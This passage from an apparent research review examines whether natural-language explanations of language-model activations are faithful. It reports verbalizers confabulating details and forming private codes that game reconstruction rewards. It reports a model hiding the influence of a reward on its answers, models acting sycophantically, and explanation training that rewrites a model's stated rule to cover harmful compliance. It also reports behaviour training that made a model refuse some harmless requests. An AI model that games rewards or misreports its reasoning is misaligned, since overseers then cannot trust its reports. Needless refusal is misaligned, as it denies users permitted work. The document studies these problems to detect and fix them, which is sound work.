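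Even so, the rate of false claims stayed flat in one study and rose moderately in the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Claude models, while Lek and colleagues measured much smaller open models. The summaries used for the warm starts also came from different models, Claude Opus 4.5 for the Claude NLAs and a small Qwen model for the reruns.

The test texts may also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on text like their training data. Lek and colleagues trained on web documents of at least 128 tokens but measured assertion risk on examples from classification datasets, some as short as the sentence about Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA that has learned to describe long documents may make up context around a single sentence, and more training on long documents could make this more likely. The studies also used different judges, but differences in definitions probably explain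 little, because both studies would count it against an explanation if it described a chronicle that isn't in the passage.

Bazzani and Mossing's results make a steady rise look less inevitable. All their evaluations, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved in the first 100 steps. Finding the cause would require testing both groups of NLAs on the same texts with the same judge throughout training.

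Reconstruction quality doesn't determine the rate of false claims. The released Qwen verbalizer has an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to its uploader, kitft, in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The rerun for the same model reached about 0.75, yet its assertion risk was 83.7 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for the released version. The FVE figures aren't strictly comparable, because the released version trained half on chat conversations and the rerun only on web text.

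### Information that reconstruction doesn't reward

Lek and colleagues also identify a blind spot in the reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose the reconstructor outputs an estimate u of length 1. Because the activation H also has length 1, the expected squared error given the explanation z is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|H-u\|^2\mid z\bigr]=2-2\,u\cdot\mu(z),\qquad \mu(z)=\mathbb{E}[H\mid z]$$

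The best estimate points in the same direction as μ(z), the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. The lowest possible error is therefore

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Two explanations with the same average get the same reward, however much they differ in what they rule out.

In the paper's example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no explanation, the average is zero and the lowest error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" leaves two possibilities, right and left, which cancel out, so the average is still zero and the error stays at 2. The explanation "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59.

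| Explanation | Possibilities left | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 2 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 2 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, but only "right or up" receives any reward, because left and right cancel out. Exact cancellation must be rare in a real model, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and it would give a true but general statement too little reward for the information it contains.

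### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. The copy is

$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,\epsilon,\qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1$$

where x is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each the copy contains.

In the four-direction example, suppose the activation points right and the noisy copy, after correcting for a, is at (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in the paper's illustration, "right" has a probability of 51 percent and "up" 44 percent, so the best estimate is near (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal", which earned nothing before, now rules out "up", so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

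The amount of noise matters. If there is almost none, the copy gives the activation away and the explanation adds nothing. If there is almost nothing but noise, the reconstructor can only guess the average, and the blind spot returns. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda$$

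Here λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, and ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Up to a term that doesn't depend on the explanation, this reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 (log 2) higher than for no explanation, because "horizontal" halves the possibilities.

The table compares the two methods on the same target models.

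| Target model | Method | Properties of the source identified | Assertion risk | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

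Flow-NLA kept assertion risk near or below its level after the warm start. Writing defects still increased, but by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation instead of 0.71 to 1.00. The explanations stayed about as useful overall, although they were slightly worse for predicting the behavior of Qwen and Apertus. Flow-NLA clearly reduces the damage from training, but most claims are still unsupported or contradicted, so it does not correct the problems already present after the warm start.

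It's less clear why Flow-NLA works. The blind spot explains why some true information earns no reward, but it doesn't explain why false details earn one, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favor unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs from the standard method in more than its objective. For instance, it scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent weights, while the standard method uses the current weights. Lek and colleagues say that differences in provider and inference also limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

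### Rewarding accurate claims directly

A more obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for claims that match the source text. Bazzani and Mossing did this with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they applied the reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vague. For a source text announcing a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event that was "likely" in a university setting, which is harder to fault but less informative.

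Applying the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. It made checkable claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness. The only clear loss was that the explanations mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a simpler version, which rewards an explanation for the share of its names and numbers that also appear in the source. Over 800 steps this share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. If this result holds up, the false details were not necessary for reconstruction at that level. But a verbalizer can also raise this score by copying names from the source or by mentioning fewer names.

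Both rewards apply only to claims that are checkable against the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to get them right. Lek and colleagues avoided this kind of supervision because it would bias explanations away from information that only the activation contains.

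## Does a good reconstruction score show that an explanation's claims are true?

A good reconstruction score shows that an explanation contains enough information for the reconstructor to produce roughly the right activation, not that its claims are true. Text that is almost entirely false can score nearly as well as more accurate text.

### An explainer that started from false statements

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on its warm-start summaries. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, varying only the instructions they gave Claude for writing the summaries.

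In one version, every summary ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, an opinion that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each summary. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9 percent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so praise of Carthage took up space that more useful words could fill.

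Training therefore removes content that doesn't help the reconstructor, but false content can help. In a third version, Claude had to make every statement false. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the text traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
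|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the source text, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. For example, the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs is plausible. They avoid the word "true" because it might suggest that a claim describes the model's computation, for which they have no ground truth.

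The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, although true claims were about ten times as common in one as in the other. In the ordinary NLA, the share of true claims also fell by almost two thirds while reconstruction improved. These percentages are low, but Lek and colleagues found similar ones for the same target model, where the source supported 7 to 16 percent of claims. Larger models do better. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes and 24 percent of its claims about details were plausible, even though its FVE was only 0.61.

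They offer two hypotheses for how false text can score so well. The first is that a few true statements are enough for a high score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the paragraph about those words contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. The second hypothesis is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor learns to decode. Both could be right. If the first explains most of the score, readers only need to learn which parts to trust, but if the second does, the false parts carry information that readers can't recover.

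### Changing one claim at a time

Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* examines individual claims. For each specific claim c in an explanation z, an editing model replaces it with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. The test then measures how far the reconstruction score falls:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here z¬c is the edited explanation. The score r̃ is a rescaled cosine similarity, where 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The edits have to change only the claim, because one editing model that also rewrote the surrounding text made grounding look about seven times as common.

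Explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1 percent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2 percent.

These figures are lower bounds because the score isn't very sensitive. In a control that used a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score picked out the topic only 28 percent of the time. Changing one claim can also have little effect if another passage repeats the same information. In *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations together worsened reconstruction much more, so the details matter a good deal collectively. Hardly any of them matters alone, so training gives the verbalizer very little incentive to get any one of them right.

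The general subject matter accounts for most of the score. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89 percent of the score, while masking the content words left only 4 percent. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about the text much less accurately than its topic. Many of the details are probably missing from the activation, or at least not in a form that such classifiers can read, but the verbalizer supplies details anyway.

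Denamganaï used an NLA's own reconstructor to choose which of two explanations better fit an activation. The correct explanation scored higher than an explanation of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, the original scored higher only 60.2 percent of the time across 35 conversations, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. This second test also assumes that the original claim was true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims from the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The results are therefore solid evidence that explanations identify their activations, but weaker evidence that reconstruction scores don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

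Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, using two training methods. Both raised the reward, but in the separate claim-by-claim audit, the grounded share was 2.5 percent with one and 2.0 percent with the other, neither reliably different from the original 2.1 percent. The reward scored grounding clause by clause, and the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the clauses being scored.

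### False words that the reconstructor relies on

Dingeto also tested NLAs on synthetic text, where the truth of every claim is known. Small language models were trained on stories that filled a template with a random name, place, object, activity and ending. The activation was taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it couldn't contain those last two.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94.

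| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. The Korean king's name was at least related to the passage, but a mirror has no connection with a compass, because the stories combine their elements at random. "Paint" is the clearest case. The activation contains nothing about the activity, so the word must signal something else.

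Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs, which covered two templates. To check that the codes were private to each verbalizer and its reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. In the parts of the explanation that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims that had been grounded stayed grounded. EVAL-X similarly exposes selectors that rely on a code, using a scorer that had no chance to learn it.

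A paraphrase test can miss these codes because a reworded story about Mia would still include a mirror. It would miss a code based on the king's name for the same reason. Denamganaï concludes from a paraphrase test that private conventions don't explain why the NLA fails to separate true claims from false ones, but the test supports this only for conventions that depend on exact wording.

It isn't clear how common such codes are in full-sized NLAs. In the audit, they would appear as claims that are false but grounded. Few specific claims of any kind were grounded on the released Qwen NLA, so strong codes in single words are probably rare there. A code spread over many details could still go undetected, so repeating the test on released NLAs with an independent reconstructor would be worthwhile.

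### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, trains the target model instead of the explainer. During the target model's training, small linear classifiers read its activations and try to predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. The model and the classifiers train together to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\bigl(h(\theta),y\bigr)$$

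The first term is the model's ordinary loss for predicting text. The second is the classifiers' error in predicting the facts y from the activation h, multiplied by a weight w. The facts come from the text, and the classifiers take the activation as input directly, so there is no explanation in which a code could develop.

For the synthetic stories, explanations from new NLAs trained on RECAP models almost always described the chosen facts correctly, and none of the five runs produced codes. The explanation for the story about Mia, for example, correctly included the forest and the compass.

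The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with 64 chosen words. The table gives some results as AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A probe is a new classifier that had no part in training the model.

| Measure | Ordinary model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
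| Words stated by the verbalizer that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe separates true claims from false ones (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Same, against lies chosen to score well (AUC) | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For the last row, an adversary replaced true words in an explanation with false ones, choosing the replacements that best preserved the reconstruction score. These lies lowered the score about 87 percent less than random lies would, so the score was almost useless for catching them. The probe still caught them on the RECAP model, because editing an explanation doesn't change the activation.

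But more than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still false. The probe is more reliable, and it could largely replace the text for content that developers have chosen in advance.

RECAP raised the model's prediction loss by 0.010 nats with 64 words, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 0.14 to 0.20 nats with 512 words. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, but using them on every tenth step preserved most of it.

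RECAP's main limitation is that it covers only what developers choose. On the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, which hadn't been chosen, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. Developers also can't choose a motive that they don't know the model has. RECAP shows what an activation contains but not whether the model uses it, and in one test altering the activation barely changed the model's behavior. Like UNIREX, RECAP requires changing the model, so an auditor can't apply it to a finished one.

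### Identifying a state and describing it

The evidence so far mostly concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check. But NLAs are attractive for their claims about what the model is doing, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't verify those even in principle.

One example is the explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second describes its role. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false description, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed activation.

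Researchers tested an explanation of an answer from Claude Haiku 3.5 by changing the model's internals, which a reconstruction score does not involve. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an analysis of its internals suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the model would probably have given some other answer.

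In the deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims mattered more to reconstruction than false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the order would be the same if the score measured closeness in meaning instead of truth. That seems right, but closeness and truth are correlated, so the score still provides weak evidence about whether claims about the text are true. Their conclusion that the score is completely insensitive to how an explanation describes a state is therefore too strong. The deletion test covered only claims about the text, so nobody has shown even a weak correlation for claims about the model's reasoning.

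### What the steering experiments show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, in which they edit an explanation and use the edit to change the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the model's activation h:

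$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some completions were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the model's plan for the rhyme.

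Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might only make the word "mouse" more likely. Their second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized. Steering with the resulting difference vector produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't tell the model to answer with an odd number, so the model had to respond to the changed incentive. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that influenced the choice. They also report that the model's behavior in this setting is brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

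Šekrst and Geld accept that the steered state affects the answer, but not that this makes the state a belief. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized.

The steering vector comes from the reconstructor, which turns any text into an activation. If a person had written both versions of the explanation without looking at the model, the reconstructor might have produced much the same vector. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can translate words into effective changes to the model, but not that the verbalizer's original claim was correct. A useful control would be to edit claims known to be false, such as an invented quotation, and check whether those edits steer the model just as well.

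Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the verbalizer more directly by adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations and checking whether the explanations changed. On all six evaluations, steering towards the idea of being tested made explanations mention it more often, and steering away made them mention it less. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to something in the activation related to testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond in the same way, so the experiment can't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

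### Whose knowledge does the text contain?

Even a true statement may not come from the activation. The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and it could infer the statement from a few clues about the input.

The same concern applies to activation oracles, which answer specific questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an oracle that receives one or more activations and a written question. Anthropic trained its oracles on questions with known answers, including yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment and questions about models instructed to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate. The oracles also learned to predict the text before or after an activation's position.

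Unlike reconstruction, this training penalizes a wrong answer directly. But the known answers come from the text or instructions that the target model received, so an oracle can also learn to infer them itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion from the clues and attribute it to the model. The question can also prompt the oracle to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent, and they consider an unprompted statement from an NLA stronger evidence.

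*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the input text. The study first appeared in September 2025, before NLAs, and covers LIT, which trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which uses an ordinary model without further training.

The first experiment used questions from earlier evaluations, such as what currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64 percent correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same language model answered 64 percent correctly when it received the input text instead of activations. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer is reading the target model's knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers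 based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

They then trained the target model on biographies of invented people, giving it knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. When the people's attributes were also invented, both methods scored zero on all six attributes tested, including country and favorite food. This test was harsh because the verbalizer would have had to produce made-up words it had never encountered. A fairer version shuffled real attributes among the people, so that a person's name no longer hinted at the answer. LIT's accuracy was then at most 8 percent on any attribute. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

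In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target model hadn't. LIT still gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target model had never encountered the invented values, so even the guesses came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

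These results are strong evidence against LIT and Patchscopes as Li and colleagues used them, but they don't show that every verbalizer has the same problem. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and activation oracles train on more varied data. In one of Anthropic's tests, a target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle had trained only on the model from before it learned the word, yet it could often name the word, which it could hardly have gotten except from the activations. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks.

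Anthropic's audit of the model with a hidden motivation is harder to interpret. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of that same model, so it had already been trained on the documents describing the motivation. It could have described the motivation from memory, even if the activation contained little about it. However, an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned many of the specific behaviors but not the underlying motivation, which suggests that the activations did matter. If the verbalizer had relied only on memory, the choice of layer should have made little difference. Whether the information came from memory or from the activation may not matter much to an auditor trying to discover the motivation, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the model was acting on that motivation in a particular conversation.

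A fair test of whether an explanation adds information has to compare it with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model reads the full transcript and estimates whether a given change to it would alter the target model's behavior, either unaided or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. An explanation that only repeats the transcript or draws inferences from it should improve these estimates little.

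## Do explanations trained against the model's actual behaviour do better?

Training explanations against the target model's behavior makes them better at predicting that behavior, and an empty explanation rarely scores well. But the largest gains come from narrow settings, and an explanation can predict a model's behavior without describing how the model produces it.

### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

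An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the target model will do on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with two language models. The target model reads, for example, a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the target model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the observer's accuracy, the simulatability gain is

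$$\mathrm{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises the observer's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent removes 30 percent of their errors, a gain of 0.3. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

This score is harder to raise with an empty explanation than a plausibility score is. An explanation that would fit any sensible model gives the observer no new information, so it doesn't raise the score. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag but its explanation cites the heart, the observer will wrongly predict that removing the tag won't change the classifier's output. The observer is also usually an existing model that isn't trained alongside the explainer, so the two have little opportunity to develop a private code.

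Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models that had no special training in explaining themselves. Their explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the observers' errors, but 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

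The score depends heavily on the test inputs. If they are too easy, the observer can predict the model's answers without the explanation. If they are too different from the original input, the explanation can't be expected to cover them. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what it believes about dollar bills. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the related concern that observers may predict from their own knowledge of the world instead of from the explanation.

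### A reward that penalizes vague answers

*Self-CTRL* turns simulatability into a training reward. In its coin experiment, a small Llama model learned to simulate flips of 100 coins and, for 50 of them, to state the coin's bias. For the other 50 it could produce heads at roughly the right rate but couldn't say what the rate was. The researchers then rewarded its statements about 40 of those coins according to how well they fitted its own flips, and held back the last 10 as a test. The reward for stating a bias p, when the model's flips contain h heads and t tails, is

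$$\phi = \frac{1}{h+t}\bigl[h\log p + t\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

If the model flips 70 heads out of 100, stating a 0.7 chance of heads scores −0.61. A noncommittal 0.5 scores −0.69 and an overconfident 0.9 scores −0.76, so vague and overconfident answers both score lower than the accurate one.

On the 10 held-out coins, the R² between stated and measured biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means they agree exactly, and 0 is no better than stating the average bias for every coin. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins scored 0.62, so training the model against its own flips worked about as well as giving it the right answers. Ten coins and one training run are too few to separate 0.64 from 0.62. The improvement from 0.24 is more certain, because R² also rose on the 40 coins used in training, from −0.23 to 0.65.

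### Changing the explanation or changing the behavior

The reward measures agreement between the bias a model states and how it flips the coins, so the model can raise it by changing either one. For example, a model that always stated a bias of 1 and always flipped heads would earn the maximum reward of 0. The researchers therefore penalized any change in how the model flipped the coins.

In general, let y be the model's response to a request x, and e its explanation in answer to a question q about how it handles such requests. Training raises the expected agreement φ by following the gradient

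$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla\log p(e\mid q)\bigr)\,\phi(e,y)\Bigr]$$

The first term changes the behavior to fit the explanation, and the second does the reverse. Developers can use either term alone or mix them.

In the second experiment in *Self-CTRL*, the model states a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving hate speech, and separately responds to individual requests. One user asked it to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The untrained model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model agreed to help, so the agreement score was 0.

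Training either the behavior or the explanation raised the score to 1. After behavior training, the model refused. After explanation training, it still agreed to help, and its new rule excluded things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the locations of public figures' homes. The new rule no longer describes something the model doesn't do, which is useful to an auditor, but the applicants are no better off.

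The table compares the agreement score on new requests with the simulatability gain on 400 borderline requests. The untrained model's gain was −0.09.

| What training changed | Agreement score | Simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Behavior | 0.77 | −0.29 |

Behavior training made the model safer. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, although the model also refused about 10 percent of harmless requests. But its rules stayed vague. The model became more cautious in general, which made its behavior easier to predict without reading the rules and left less room for the rules to improve observers' predictions.

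### Vague rules and lenient judges

A rule written in English doesn't assign an exact probability to each response, so *Self-CTRL* relies on a language model to judge whether a response follows the rule. Without further precautions, the target model often converged on "be safe" as the principle for every category, which almost any response can satisfy.

The researchers responded by merging overlapping categories and asking for concrete criteria, such as what the model won't write, what it will, and under what conditions. They also used eight judges with conflicting moral outlooks, expecting them to disagree if a rule was too loose. But all eight were the same Llama model with different instructions, so they may miss the same problems.

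These measures made the rules more specific but not always more relevant. After explanation training, the rule for requests about human control of AI excluded hacking credit card systems, describing suicide methods and giving instructions for physical harm. The model then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over product priorities. All eight judges accepted the policy as consistent with the rule, even though they were instructed to reject any rule on a different topic.

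The judges check whether a rule permits a response, which is an easier test to pass than whether the rule predicts it. The researchers consider this the method's biggest limitation. They tried asking judges for the probability of each response, but the probabilities varied too little to train on.

In the paper's best-known result, Gemini acted as an outside auditor, reading each rule and writing new requests that the model should refuse if the rule were accurate. The untrained model refused 36 percent of these requests, and the model with trained explanations refused 92 percent. The trained model also complied with 99 percent of the requests that its rules allowed. But a rule that lists only extreme harms leads the auditor to write extreme requests. One asked how to engineer a highly contagious and lethal virus, which most safety-trained models would refuse to explain whatever rule they stated.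 Some of the rise from 36 to 92 percent may therefore come from easier tests.

The gain of 0.81 is better evidence, because the 400 borderline requests didn't depend on the rules. But a narrow rule might still help mainly because the observer can infer from it that the model complies with nearly everything short of an extreme harm. That would be true and worth knowing, but it wouldn't show where the model starts refusing. Comparing the observer with one that always predicts compliance would help to show whether this explains the gain.

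Easy training inputs cause a similar problem. When the researchers applied the method to Qwen3-8B, the model complied with nearly every training request, so vague rules fitted its behaviour as well as precise ones, and simulatability improved little.

### Planted hints and more general questions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied the same idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. An observer reads the model's reasoning and predicts what the model would answer without the hint. Training favors reasoning that makes this prediction correct. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to be explicit about the hint's influence.

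In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and didn't mention her opinion as an influence. After training, the model was just as sycophantic, but its reasoning showed the influence. It wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

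The main score for hints combines the share of influential hints that the observer catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with its share of false alarms (the false positive rate, FPR):

$$G=\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$$

An observer that always predicts the hint had no effect gets a score of zero. Training raised the observer's score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On a set of logic questions, the observer detected 87 percent of influential hints, up from 12 percent before training, with false alarms below 3 percent.

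Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, an observer who saw only the original answer improved as well, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming more consistent rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative.

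One gain is measured in G and the other in plain accuracy, so they aren't on the same scale. They also come from separate training runs, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two settings. Still, learning to admit the influence of a conspicuous hint is evidently much easier than learning to give reasoning that generalizes. The gain also depends on the type of hint. For Qwen3-235B, training raised G from 34 to 72 percent when hints favored an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent when they argued against one.

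### Finding causes by editing prompts

*Would this change your answer?* replaces planted hints with behavior that arises by itself. Its method, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
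3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, runs the target model again and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made such a mistake in 1 of 30.

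Further edits narrowed down the cause. Naming the parameters "upper" and "lower" still produced the error about 57 percent of the time, so it didn't depend on the exact words. Showing the function without the surrounding code made little difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73 percent. Gemma was evidently relying on names that suggest a range, even though it often traced the arithmetic correctly.

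Each experiment also provides a test question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would substantially change how often the error occurs. An edit counts as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15.

### What activation-reading tools added

The comparison of explanation tools used 1,294 of these questions about Gemma. The table gives the AUC for three observers that read the transcript, with or without a tool's help.

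| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

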